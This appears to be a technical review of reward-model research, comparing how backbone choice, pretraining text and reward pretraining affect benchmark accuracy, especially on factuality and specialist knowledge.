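| Tulu 8B RL | 72.4 | 60.2 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 57.9 | 61.7 |
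| Llama 8B Instruct | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 69.1 | 60.6 | 74.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |

Every backbone did 8 to 13 points worse on factuality when trained on the Skywork mix alone than on the Tulu mix alone. The backbones evidently held information about accuracy that the Skywork pairs had not taught the reward models to use. But GPT-4o labelled the Tulu pairs and also helped to label the factuality answers in the benchmark, so part of the difference could come from the Tulu mix teaching the reward models to share GPT-4o's judgements, including its mistakes.

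Malik and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters most for mathematics, and they see no clear trend for the preference data. Qwen's lead varies, however, and was only 0.6 points over Llama 8B with the Tulu mix alone. The table shows the run with the best average over all domains, which for Qwen made two passes over the Tulu pairs. A run that made one pass had nearly the same average (63.4 against 63.7) but scored 70.5 in mathematics instead of 64.5, so a training choice that hardly affects the overall score can change the mathematics score by six points.

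The backbone also influences which models' answers a reward model favours. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how different reward models ranked them. Reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Llama and Tulu did the same for their own families. The effect was slight but persisted among reward models trained on the same preference data. A benchmark that took most of its correct answers from one family would inflate the scores of reward models from that family, which is one reason RewardBench 2 takes answers from many.

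### Pretraining or post-training?

All the backbones so far had been post-trained, which could explain many of the differences. To check, Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from the purely pretrained versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, using both preference sets.

| Backbone | Average | Factuality | Math | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
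| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 69.9 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 87.6 |

Post-training raised Llama's Ties score by 22.3 points, but its factuality score by only 2.3 and its mathematics score by half a point. Any pretrained model of this size can name the colours of the rainbow, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain a low Ties score. Post-training seems instead to make it easier to train the backbone to treat several right answers alike.

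Qwen's advantage in mathematics was mostly there before post-training. The pretrained Qwen model led the pretrained Llama model by 7.1 points, compared with 9.9 for the Instruct versions. This is the best evidence in either study that something about pretraining affects what a reward model can detect, but it is modest, since 7.1 points is 13 problems and the two pretrained models differ in more than their pretraining text.

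Ahrabian and colleagues found a similar pattern on the original RewardBench. Reward models trained with regression scored 72.9 when built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 83.2 when built on the Instruct version. Most of the difference came from safety, which rose from 64.7 to 84.6, and from the harder chat questions, which rose from 53.7 to 68.2. Ordinary chat barely changed because the pretrained backbone already scored 93.9. Reasoning rose from 79.1 to 84.7 with the Instruct version but fell to 74.0 with Hermes 3, another post-trained version of the same model, so the effect of post-training depends on the recipe.

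### Do preference optimisation and reinforcement learning harm a backbone?

The two studies' results appear to conflict on the later stages of post-training. Both used the same three Tulu 8B models and found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved on the pretrained Llama. Ahrabian and colleagues' scores then fell from 84.2 after SFT to 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues' average rose from 68.2 after SFT to 68.7 after DPO and did not change after reinforcement learning.

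| Preference data and test | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 with regression, RewardBench | 84.2 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| HelpSteer2 with Bradley-Terry, RewardBench | 62.1 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| Tulu mix, RewardBench 2 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Skywork mix, RewardBench 2 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Tulu and Skywork mixes, RewardBench 2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 68.7 |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Malik and colleagues also got their best average from the SFT version when they used either preference set alone. The combined set reversed the order, but only by half a point, and pairs of their runs with the same listed settings differ by about one point. Their results are therefore best read as showing little or no effect. This does not explain the four-point drop that Ahrabian and colleagues found.

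The amount of preference data is one plausible reason. HelpSteer2 is less than a thirtieth of the size of the combined Tulu and Skywork mixes, so a reward model trained on it must rely more heavily on its backbone's initial hidden states. If DPO and reinforcement learning make those hidden states slightly less useful, a large preference set may compensate and a small one may not. The small losses with the Tulu and Skywork mixes on their own fit this explanation, though they are close to the noise.

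The tests differ too. In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, the reasoning score fell from 85.8 to 78.5, which accounts for nearly half of the overall drop. Most of the reasoning items are about code, and RewardBench 2 has no code domain. The researchers were surprised that reinforcement learning meant to improve Tulu's mathematics didn't help in this category, and they did not determine the cause.

Overlap in the training data may also matter. Ai2 had already used the Tulu preference pairs in the DPO stage, so the DPO and RL backbones had less to gain from training on them again. HelpSteer2 and the Skywork pairs overlap less with the backbones' earlier training, which makes the rows of the table hard to compare directly. The evidence also all comes from one series of models, so another developer's DPO or reinforcement learning might behave differently.

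*Nemotron-Cascade* compared reward models built on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct and Qwen3 14B, both trained on the same 82,000 preference pairs. Qwen3 can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. Qwen2.5 scored 93.2 on RewardBench, while Qwen3 scored 91.7 in its direct mode and 46.4 in its reasoning mode, which is worse than guessing. Qwen3's pretraining was the same in both modes, so the pretraining data can't explain the 45-point gap between them. The paper suggests that the preference data may have suited the reasoning mode badly, and that Qwen3's post-training may have favoured mathematics and code over general human preferences.

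### Backbones that also process images

Among backbones that handle both images and text, performance also depends on the model family. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from several of these backbones on about 200,000 preference pairs. On a benchmark with images, Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose the better answer 93.5% of the time, against 83.7% for Intern-VL3 8B. On the text-only RewardBench, Intern-VL did better, scoring 84.0 to Qwen's 75.8. With seven datasets totaling 2.8 million pairs, the gap shrank from 9.8 points to 2.8 on the image benchmark and from 8.2 to 5.1 on RewardBench. Some of the original difference between the families therefore came from a shortage of suitable preference data. Text-only Qwen models also did better on text than Qwen2.5-VL when both were trained on the same text pairs. This could be because training on images displaces some ability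 with text, but the models also differ in other ways.

### What changes along with the text

None of these comparisons isolates the pretraining corpus. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are close in size, but Alibaba trained its model on 18 trillion tokens and Meta used 15 trillion. The two also differ in architecture, tokenizer and post-training, any of which could affect a reward model. The tokenizer, for instance, determines how a model splits up numbers, which might matter for checking arithmetic. The quantity of text is not decisive, since Gemma 2 9B had the best regression score of all 40 backbones after pretraining on only 8 trillion tokens.

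Comparing successive generations of one model family comes closer to a controlled comparison. The 40 models include three generations of Qwen, in three similar sizes, and Alibaba greatly increased the amount of pretraining text across these generations. The table gives the RewardBench scores that Ahrabian and colleagues obtained with regression training, followed by the number of pretraining tokens, in trillions, in brackets.

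| Generation | About 0.5 billion weights | 1.5 to 1.8 billion | About 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 | 62.6 (2.4) | 63.0 (2.4) | 75.2 (4) |
| Qwen2 | 61.9 (12) | 72.9 (7) | 81.0 (7) |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.0 (18) | 78.6 (18) | 86.5 (18) |

In the two larger sizes, scores rose by 11 to 16 points as the corpus grew. In the smallest size, they fell slightly even though the corpus grew more than sevenfold. A model with half a billion weights may be unable to retain enough of the additional text to benefit, but the Bradley-Terry scores for the same models rose from 57.7 to 61.6, so the decline may be due to chance variation in training.

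Alibaba revised its post-training as well as its pretraining text with each generation. The largest improvement at 7 billion weights, from 51.8 to 72.8, was on the harder chat questions, which are among the items where post-training made the most difference for Llama. Reasoning improved by 9.4 points, but we can't tell from the scores how much of that came from more text, better text or better post-training.

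The same problem affects the differences in values that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma reward models, since those families differ in much more than their pretraining corpora. The three Tulu models allow post-training to be studied on its own because they share one pretrained model. Doing the same for pretraining would require models with the same architecture, size, tokenizer and post-training, but pretrained on different text.

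## Experiments that change the training text itself

Researchers can change the text behind a reward model by pretraining the backbone on a different corpus, continuing the pretraining of a finished model on extra text, or adding a stage of reward pretraining. In reward pretraining, the reward model itself trains on a large amount of unlabelled or automatically labelled text before it trains on human preferences. Nearly all the published experiments use this last method, which usually takes far less compute than pretraining a backbone again. These experiments keep the backbone the same, unlike comparisons between model families. But the backbone has already trained on trillions of tokens by then, so they mostly measure what extra text adds and are weaker evidence about gaps in the original corpus.

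### Votes on public forums

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced preference model pretraining, a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on human preferences. In this stage, the reward model trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where readers vote on answers, and from Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted. It then needed fewer human labels to reach a given accuracy, even when the comparisons had little in common with the human preference data, as when training on Stack Exchange answers was followed by training on summaries.

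Askell and colleagues also tried a stage that only trained the model to tell human writing from machine writing. This worked well too, so the benefit does not depend on preference labels. Alibaba later used preference model pretraining for its first Qwen models. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the resulting model generalised well to preference data unlike the data it was trained on, even before fine-tuning.

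Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, compared several forums as sources of training pairs. For each forum, they trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 7B on 800,000 pairs of answers, treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They also trained a model on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone.

| Source of the pairs | Questions with known answers (PPE) | Helpfulness and harmlessness (RMB) | RewardBench | Chat, code, maths and safety (RM-Bench) |
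|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Reddit | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |

Stack Exchange was the best of the three forums on every test, but the forums differ in how people vote as well as in their text. Stack Exchange users tend to vote for answers that solve the problem, while on Reddit a good joke can get the most votes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the voting from the effect of the text.

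Training on votes from the mathematics board alone nearly matched training on votes from the whole of Stack Exchange, even on tests that have little to do with mathematics. Mathematics answers contain almost nothing about safety or everyday chat, so the reward model probably learned from the votes to use distinctions that Qwen2.5 could already make.

Wang, Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange preference pairs. On tests with objectively correct answers, the larger models improved on more of the benchmarks as the number of pairs grew, while the smaller ones improved little or not at all. Every model saw the same pairs, so the difference must come from the pretrained models themselves. The larger ones may have retained more knowledge from pretraining, or they may learn better from noisy votes.

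### Learning from raw web pages

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on ordinary web pages about mathematics, without votes or other human labels. They joined the pages into one long stream and cut it into passages of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each passage served as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the response.

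The reward model processes a batch of B passages at a time and scores every response against every prompt. For each prompt, the true continuation counts as chosen and the other B − 1 continuations in the batch count as rejected. The main part of the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all these comparisons:

L_BT = (1/B) Σᵢ (1/(B − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} −log σ( r(pᵢ, cᵢ) − r(pᵢ, cⱼ) )

Here pᵢ is the i-th prompt, cᵢ is its true continuation, and cⱼ is the continuation of another passage. With 32 passages, a batch contains 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The 11 million training tokens make up only about 7,200 passages, but these provide more than 220,000 comparisons.

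A second term keeps the scores close to zero:

L = L_BT + c · L_centre, where L_centre is the average of r(pᵢ, cᵢ)² plus the average of r(pᵢ, cⱼ)²

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so without this term the scores can drift or grow very large. Fan and colleagues set c to 0.01, so a score of 1 adds 0.01 to the penalty and a score of 10 adds 1. The term mattered most for best-of-N on school mathematics problems. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small N and then fell below that of random selection.

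The researchers measured the gain in RewardBench 2 score over the same backbone with an untrained head. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 3B with pretraining but no post-training. The first row is the standard setting, and each other row changes one part of it.

| Setting | Maths | Safety | Other domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineMath corpus, cuts anywhere, batches of 32 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
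| InfiWebMath corpus | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| Batches of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batches of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |

These are all peak gains, and the peaks in one row can come from different moments in training. The peaks in the row for cuts between sentences can't all come from the same moment, because the average gain is smaller than every one of the gains it averages. No single reward model necessarily achieved all the gains in a row, so the results look somewhat better than they are.

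The first two rows come close to testing the effect of the text alone, because they differ only in corpus, with the same backbone, number of tokens and training method. Both corpora consist of mathematical pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Earlier work also found FineMath the better of the two for continued pretraining of language models, so its lead here is plausible.

The lead is small, however. In mathematics it is 1.9 points, or three or four of the benchmark's 183 problems, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary across repeated runs. When Fan and colleagues attached five different random heads to the 3B backbone, the average RewardBench 2 score was about 26, with a 95% confidence interval from 22.3 to 29.7, so a difference of 2.4 points between two corpora could easily be due to chance.

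The way the pages were cut made a much larger difference, 6.9 points on average. When cuts can fall anywhere, many passages in a batch are neighbouring pieces of the same page. The wrong continuations then share a topic and vocabulary with the right one, so the model has to work out which one follows. The sentence-based method discards many passages and leaves batches of unrelated ones, which a model can tell apart by topic. How much a reward model learns from much the same text can therefore depend heavily on the comparisons that researchers build from it.

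Fan and colleagues chose mathematics because it clearly separates tests inside the training domain from tests outside it, but their experiment had no control with text on another subject. The 16-point gain in mathematics therefore may not be due to the mathematical content of the text. Pages about cooking or law might also teach a model to check whether a response follows from its prompt, and that skill might help most with mathematics problems. The strong general results from the Stack Exchange mathematics board are a reason to take this possibility seriously.

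The final scores were also modest. The Llama 3B model scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives about 25. A Qwen2.5 7B Instruct backbone scored 57.0, while the best of the other 7B reward models that Fan and colleagues list from the leaderboard scored 68.8.

Fan and colleagues also used their Qwen-based reward model to train a policy, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on competition mathematics. The policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, close to the 41.9% and 43.9% it reached with two Skywork reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. But it also rose to 39.9% when the reward model had an untrained head, so training on web text accounts for only about two of the 15 points. The rest may come from the policy learning to finish its answers in the required format and length, or from useful directions that a random head happens to pick up. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy,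 the web-trained reward model was 0.9 points ahead of the untrained one.

### Text that matches the task

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) varied the subject of the training text. They built a generative reward model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the letter A or B for the better one. They started from Llama models that Meta had already post-trained and added two stages of their own.

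In the first stage, the model sees prompts with two responses each, but no labels. It learns to generate both responses, one after the other:

L = −log π(y_a, y_b | x) = −log π(y_a | x) − log π(y_b | x, y_a)

Here π is the probability that the model assigns, x is the prompt, and y_a and y_b are the two responses. The second term trains the model to predict one response from the other, which requires it to learn something about how answers to the same prompt differ. In the second stage, the model trains on labelled preference pairs. The first stage counts as reward pretraining because it is meant to prepare a reward model, but its objective is next-token prediction, as in continued pretraining.

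To test the effect of subject matter, the researchers gave three versions of the model 100,000 unlabelled response pairs each, then trained each on 5,000 pairs of summaries labelled to show which was better. A fourth model skipped the first stage. The table gives each model's accuracy at picking the better summary.

| Text in the first stage | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 74.7 |
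| General prompts and responses, including some summaries | 71.6 |
| General prompts and responses, with summaries removed | 67.4 |
| None | 56.5 |

This is the clearest published evidence that the subject of the unlabelled text affects what a reward model can judge. The first three versions differ only in that text, and accuracy rises by 7.3 points from the least relevant text to the most relevant. GPT-4o filtered the text for the third version, so a few summaries may have remained, which would make the measured effect too small.

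The Reddit summaries, however, probably overstate the benefit of relevant text. They came from the same collection of posts and summaries as the labelled pairs, so the model could have learned patterns specific to that collection, such as the usual length of a summary, as well as something general about summarising. The comparison between the two general sets avoids most of this problem and shows a difference of 4.2 points.

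The bottom row is harder to interpret because the paper says only that this model was trained on the task's own preference data, not whether it shares GRAM's other features, such as softened labels. Some of the 10.9-point gap between the last two rows may therefore come from differences in design. Still, most of the first stage's benefit seems to come from training on responses of any kind, with a smaller gain from responses on the right subject.

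The first stage helped less when labels were plentiful. With 400,000 labelled general pairs, removing it lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points. On the summaries, with 5,000 labelled pairs, the general version scored 15.1 points higher than the model with no first stage. Wang, Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern with forum votes, where the gains were largest for the smallest set of human preferences.

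*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) added next-token prediction to reward training. The reward model keeps its original output layer alongside the scalar head. The head learns from preference pairs while the output layer continues training on text generation, which discourages large changes to the backbone's hidden states. This text normally comes from the preference pairs, but in one experiment the researchers replaced it with web pages, books and scientific papers from RedPajama, an open pretraining corpus.

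With 400,000 labeled examples, the pretraining text (RedPajama) worked as well as the preference text, and both beat an ordinary reward model. With 40,000, the preference text worked better. This agrees with the results from *GRAM*, where text close to the task also helped most when there were few labels. But the preference text consists of prompts and responses, while RedPajama mostly doesn't, so the difference could come from format rather than subject.

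### Telling language models apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They pretrained reward models on text written by language models, to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model. They called the method POLAR, for policy discriminative learning.

The idea comes from a known result about reinforcement learning. If training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀, then the best possible policy π* satisfies

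r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. A response earns a high reward if the best policy is much more likely to produce it than the initial policy is. A reward therefore amounts to a comparison between two policies, and Dou and colleagues reasoned that a model with practice in telling policies apart would be a good starting point for any reward.

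To build the training data, they took the openings of documents from a pretraining corpus and had language models continue them. For each opening x, one model wrote two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and a different model wrote one, b. The reward model reads the opening and two continuations together, and the loss is

L = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

Training raises the reward model's score for two texts by the same model above its score for two texts by different models. The data contained 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 sources, including 78 intermediate versions of one model. The 7-billion-parameter reward model started from a pretrained InternLM2.5 model and took about 160,000 GPU hours to train.

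The second stage introduces human preferences through 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people ranked from best to worst. The best response becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst when comparing each with it. Unlike ordinary reward models, the finished model always needs a reference answer.

On science and engineering questions, POLAR's 7B model agreed with human preferences 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model. An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time, casts doubt on how much of this gain came from the extra pretraining. Without that pretraining, the 7B model still scored 77.4% on those questions, and its score fell to 54.8% when the researchers also removed the reference answers. Averaged over all tasks, the 7B model scored 76.3% with the extra pretraining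 and 76.5% without it. The 1.8B model scored 74.0% with it and 72.6% without it.

Pretraining made a clearer difference when the reward models were used to train a policy. The table shows the results for InternLM3 8B Instruct after training with different versions of the 7B reward model. Each column averages several benchmarks.

| Reward model | General tasks | Instruction following | Coding | Reasoning | Maths | Knowledge | All 20 benchmarks |
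|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 24.1 | 62.7 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 83.1 | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| Full POLAR | 37.4 | 73.3 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Without POLAR pretraining | 31.1 | 68.3 | 79.0 | 67.5 | 83.8 | 64.1 | 60.8 |
| Without pretraining or references | 31.1 | 68.3 | 76.7 | 66.2 | 83.1 | 62.1 | 59.7 |

The extra pretraining added 6.2 points on general tasks, which are mostly open-ended conversation, and 5.0 on instruction following, but only 0.4 on knowledge and 0.6 on coding. This is roughly what we might expect from the objective, because a reward model can often distinguish language models by their tone, structure and thoroughness without assessing whether their answers are correct. The reference answer also supplies many of the facts, so the reward model needs less knowledge of its own.

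In one of the paper's examples, the form of an answer strongly affected the finished model's scores. The question was how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference answer was a short sentence giving the correct count, three. A similar short sentence scored −1.3. A correct answer that spelled out the word first scored −6.5, closer to the −9.9 for a short wrong answer.

The ablation also doesn't show what the text contributed, because it removes the trillions of tokens, the objective and the computation together. A fairer control would give the backbone the same text and a similar amount of training, but with ordinary next-token prediction. A version without the medical or legal openings would show whether subject matter had any effect.

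### The missing test of the pretraining corpus

None of these experiments changes the text on which the backbone first learned language. Testing the effect of that text would require backbones that differ only in their pretraining corpus, each turned into a reward model with the same preference pairs, and no one appears to have published such a test. Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary pretraining text in their RoBERTa experiment, but their models classified sentences rather than scoring responses.

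Language-model developers routinely do the first half of this test, which is to train otherwise identical models on different data. *Dolma* (2024), which introduced an open corpus of three trillion tokens, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on different versions of the data, keeping the architecture and training the same. It evaluated them as language models, by checking which of several possible answers each model gave the highest probability, and did not train reward models from them.

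Other suitable backbones exist. The Pythia models come in pairs, one trained on a corpus called the Pile and the other on a copy with duplicates removed, but both versions cover the same subjects. DataComp-LM, a benchmark for pretraining data, fixes the model and the training recipe and lets entrants choose the text. The models from *Deep Ignorance* (2025) may be the best suited, because researchers pretrained them with and without documents about dangerous biology. Comparing reward models built from them could show directly whether removing a subject from the pretraining text leaves a gap in the scores.

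A new experiment could use drug doses as its example. Researchers would prepare three corpora of equal size, keeping all the text about medicines in the first, a tenth of it in the second and none in the third. They would replace the removed text with other text of similar quality. They would then pretrain two models on each corpus, with different random starting weights, to see how much results vary by chance. All six models would have the same architecture, tokenizer and training schedule. Finally, researchers would turn each model into a reward model by training it on the same preference pairs, none of them about medicines.

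The test would consist of matched answers that differ only in the dose, along with similar pairs on an unrelated subject such as geography. If A is accuracy, the effect of removing the medical text is

effect = (A_full − A_cut on doses) − (A_full − A_cut on geography)

The subtraction removes any general difference in quality between the two models. If accuracy on doses fell from 72% to 61% and accuracy on geography fell from 74% to 73%, the effect would be 11 − 1 = 10 points. With 1,000 pairs on each subject and accuracies near 70%, the standard error would be about three points, so a 10-point effect would be clearly distinguishable from chance. With only 183 pairs on each, the number of mathematics problems in RewardBench 2, the standard error would be almost seven points.

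The compute required is manageable for small models. Pretraining takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 1.2 billion weights and 150 billion tokens needs about 10²¹ operations. A modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 750 hours. Six models would take 4,500 GPU hours, about as much as Ahrabian and colleagues used to train their reward models, and less than a thirtieth of what POLAR's 7B model required. The main risk is that models this small retain too little information about medicines even when trained on the full corpus, in which case removing the text would have no visible effect.

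Two additions would help explain a positive result. Before any reward training, researchers could use linear probes on the backbones to check whether the hidden states separate right doses from wrong ones. They could then run a second round of reward training with preference pairs about some medicines and test the models on others. If the gap also closed for medicines left out of the pairs, the backbone must have held the relevant knowledge in a weak or unused form. If it closed only for the medicines in the pairs, that would suggest the backbone lacked the facts, and developers would have to supply them through more text or an outside source.

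## Factual accuracy and specialist knowledge

A reward model normally scores a response using only the prompt, the response itself and its own weights, so it can tell a true claim from a false one only through associations that its backbone formed during pretraining.

Suppose a prompt asks which famous band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. One response names Oasis, which is correct, and another names Blur. If Oasis and the Boardwalk often appeared together in the pretraining corpus, the hidden states for the two responses will probably differ in a way the reward head can use. If the concert appeared only once, the link may be too weak to affect the scores, which will then depend on other things, such as which band appeared more often overall.

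Long responses make this harder. A wrong date in the middle of a 600-word answer affects the score only if information about the error reaches the last token.

### Rare facts

Researchers knew before 2025 that language models recall a fact better when it appears more often in the pretraining corpus. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more pretraining documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. Researchers often took results like this to mean that models had never memorised the rare facts.

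In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 language models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. The models produced more than four million answers. To test storage, the researchers showed each model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and had it supply the missing name, date or place, once by continuing the sentence and once by answering a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two ran in the same direction as the Wikipedia text (where did Oasis play their first concert?) and two in reverse (who played their first concert at the Boardwalk?).

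A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight attempts, are right. The two definitions are then:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks that include the passage.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four questions that leave the passage out.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were frontier models in late 2025, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The share of facts that frontier models encoded was only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, but the share they could recall was often more than 25 points lower.

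Some of that contrast comes from the definitions, because passing one task out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model passes each question independently, with probability 0.95 if the fact is popular and 0.85 if it is obscure.

| | Popular fact | Obscure fact | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded: 1 − (1 − p)² | 99.8% | 97.8% | 2 |
| Known: p⁴ | 81.5% | 52.2% | 29 |

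This made-up model reproduces the reported pattern even though it has no special difficulty in recall. Real results for the same fact are far from independent, so the true effect of the definitions must be smaller. Still, many of the facts that count as stored but not known may be ones the model gets right most of the time.

Another of the study's results is harder to explain away and matters more for reward models. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they had to pick it from four options. A reward model only has to recognise that the name Oasis fits, because the response already contains it.

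### Recognising an answer that the model can't produce

The study by Gekhman and colleagues comes close to testing a reward model directly. They measured a model's knowledge of a question by collecting right and wrong answers, scoring them all, and calculating

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

Two right answers and five wrong ones make ten right-wrong pairs, so a method that orders nine of them correctly has a K of 0.9. K is the same measure as accuracy on preference pairs. One of their scoring methods was the linear probe mentioned earlier, a classifier that is nearly a reward model with a frozen backbone. They trained it on about 2,000 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and tested it on about 1,700 others of the same four kinds.

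Across three models with seven to nine billion weights, K was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the classifier than with the best method that used only the model's output probabilities. The relative gain was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B, so how much a head can add may vary a good deal between backbones of similar size.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions all of them were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer by hand, the classifier ranked it above all the wrong ones in 9% of the questions, even though the model had never generated it. A reward model might therefore recognise facts that its own backbone would never state. This is little help in best-of-N if the policy also fails to generate those facts, because the right answer won't be among the candidates. Choosing the sampled answer that the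 classifier ranked highest improved accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's default answer. The researchers estimated that a further 40% relative gain was out of reach because the right answers were never sampled.

These were short answers to simple questions, so the results probably overstate how well reward models do, since they mostly score long responses. The results still suggest that small and large backbones have different problems. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models encode more facts, so a small reward model is more likely to lack the fact altogether, and reweighting by the head can't supply it. A large one probably has the fact, if it is the kind that Wikipedia covers, and the difficulty is getting it to influence the score. The 95% to 98% figure is probably too high for medicine or law, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia in their corpora, whereas a specialist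 source such as a hospital's dosing protocol may appear once or not at all.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The factuality questions in RewardBench 2 show that the source of the wrong answers matters a great deal. Malik and colleagues collected answers from nine language models, asking some simply to answer the question and instructing others to make subtle factual errors as well. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers built each item from one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate of the four and discarded the items where it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30% of the total.

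One of the resulting questions asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One rejected answer is mostly sensible but falsely adds that Test cricket awards a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. Another gives each team at least four innings in a Test match, when the maximum is two.

When Malik and colleagues built trial versions of the benchmark, reward models did worst on the version whose wrong answers all contained natural errors. There were too few of these for a full test, so the final version mixes 213 questions with natural errors and 269 with planted ones. (These add up to 482, slightly more than the 475 that the paper lists for the finished benchmark.)

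The researchers conclude that reward models are good at spotting planted errors but don't investigate why. One plausible reason is that a planted error is something the model would otherwise have been unlikely to write. Suppose a language model gives the correct year for some event a probability of 0.6, but is instructed to make mistakes and writes a year with a probability of 0.01. A reward model's backbone, if it was pretrained on similar text, will probably give that year a low probability too. A natural error arises when the language model gives the wrong year the probability of 0.6. The reward model's backbone may well contain the same false association, and then the reward model would score the wrong answer above the right one. Natural errors probably also cluster around rare facts, where the associations are weakest. And an instruction to make mistakes might change the style of an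 answer in ways that a reward model can detect even if its backbone never learned the facts.

The benchmark's factuality scores probably overstate how well reward models catch real mistakes. Nearly all the errors a reward model encounters during training are natural, but more than half of the benchmark's factuality questions use planted ones. The filter also removed cases on which two strong language models disagreed, which are likely to include many of the hardest.

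The leaderboard also suggests that the test measures more than stored knowledge. Skywork's reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 84.6 on factuality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 75.5, though it almost certainly stores far more facts. The Skywork model may do better because training on preference pairs taught it to give factual errors more weight, or because it is more sensitive to the stylistic traces of planted errors.

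### Questions that need an expert

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built on Gemma 2 27B. The model writes criteria for the question, critiques each response against them, and gives scores from 1 to 10. To see why it failed, the researchers read ten randomly chosen mistakes from each benchmark. The criteria were usually sensible, but the critiques were often wrong, either because the task was too complex (counting, for example) or because the model lacked expert knowledge. In a few cases the researchers disagreed with the benchmark's label. Ten mistakes per benchmark is too small a sample to show how common each cause is.

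One of their examples involves current prices, which no pretraining corpus can contain. A user asks a chatbot for cryptocurrency prices and complains that they are out of date. One reply says that the chatbot has no access to live data and explains where to look, while the other offers an apology and new prices. DeepSeek-GRM's critique praised the new prices as accurate, though the model had no way to check them. It still scored the first reply higher, 7 to 5, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. The benchmark's label may be wrong, since a chatbot without live data would have had to make the prices up.

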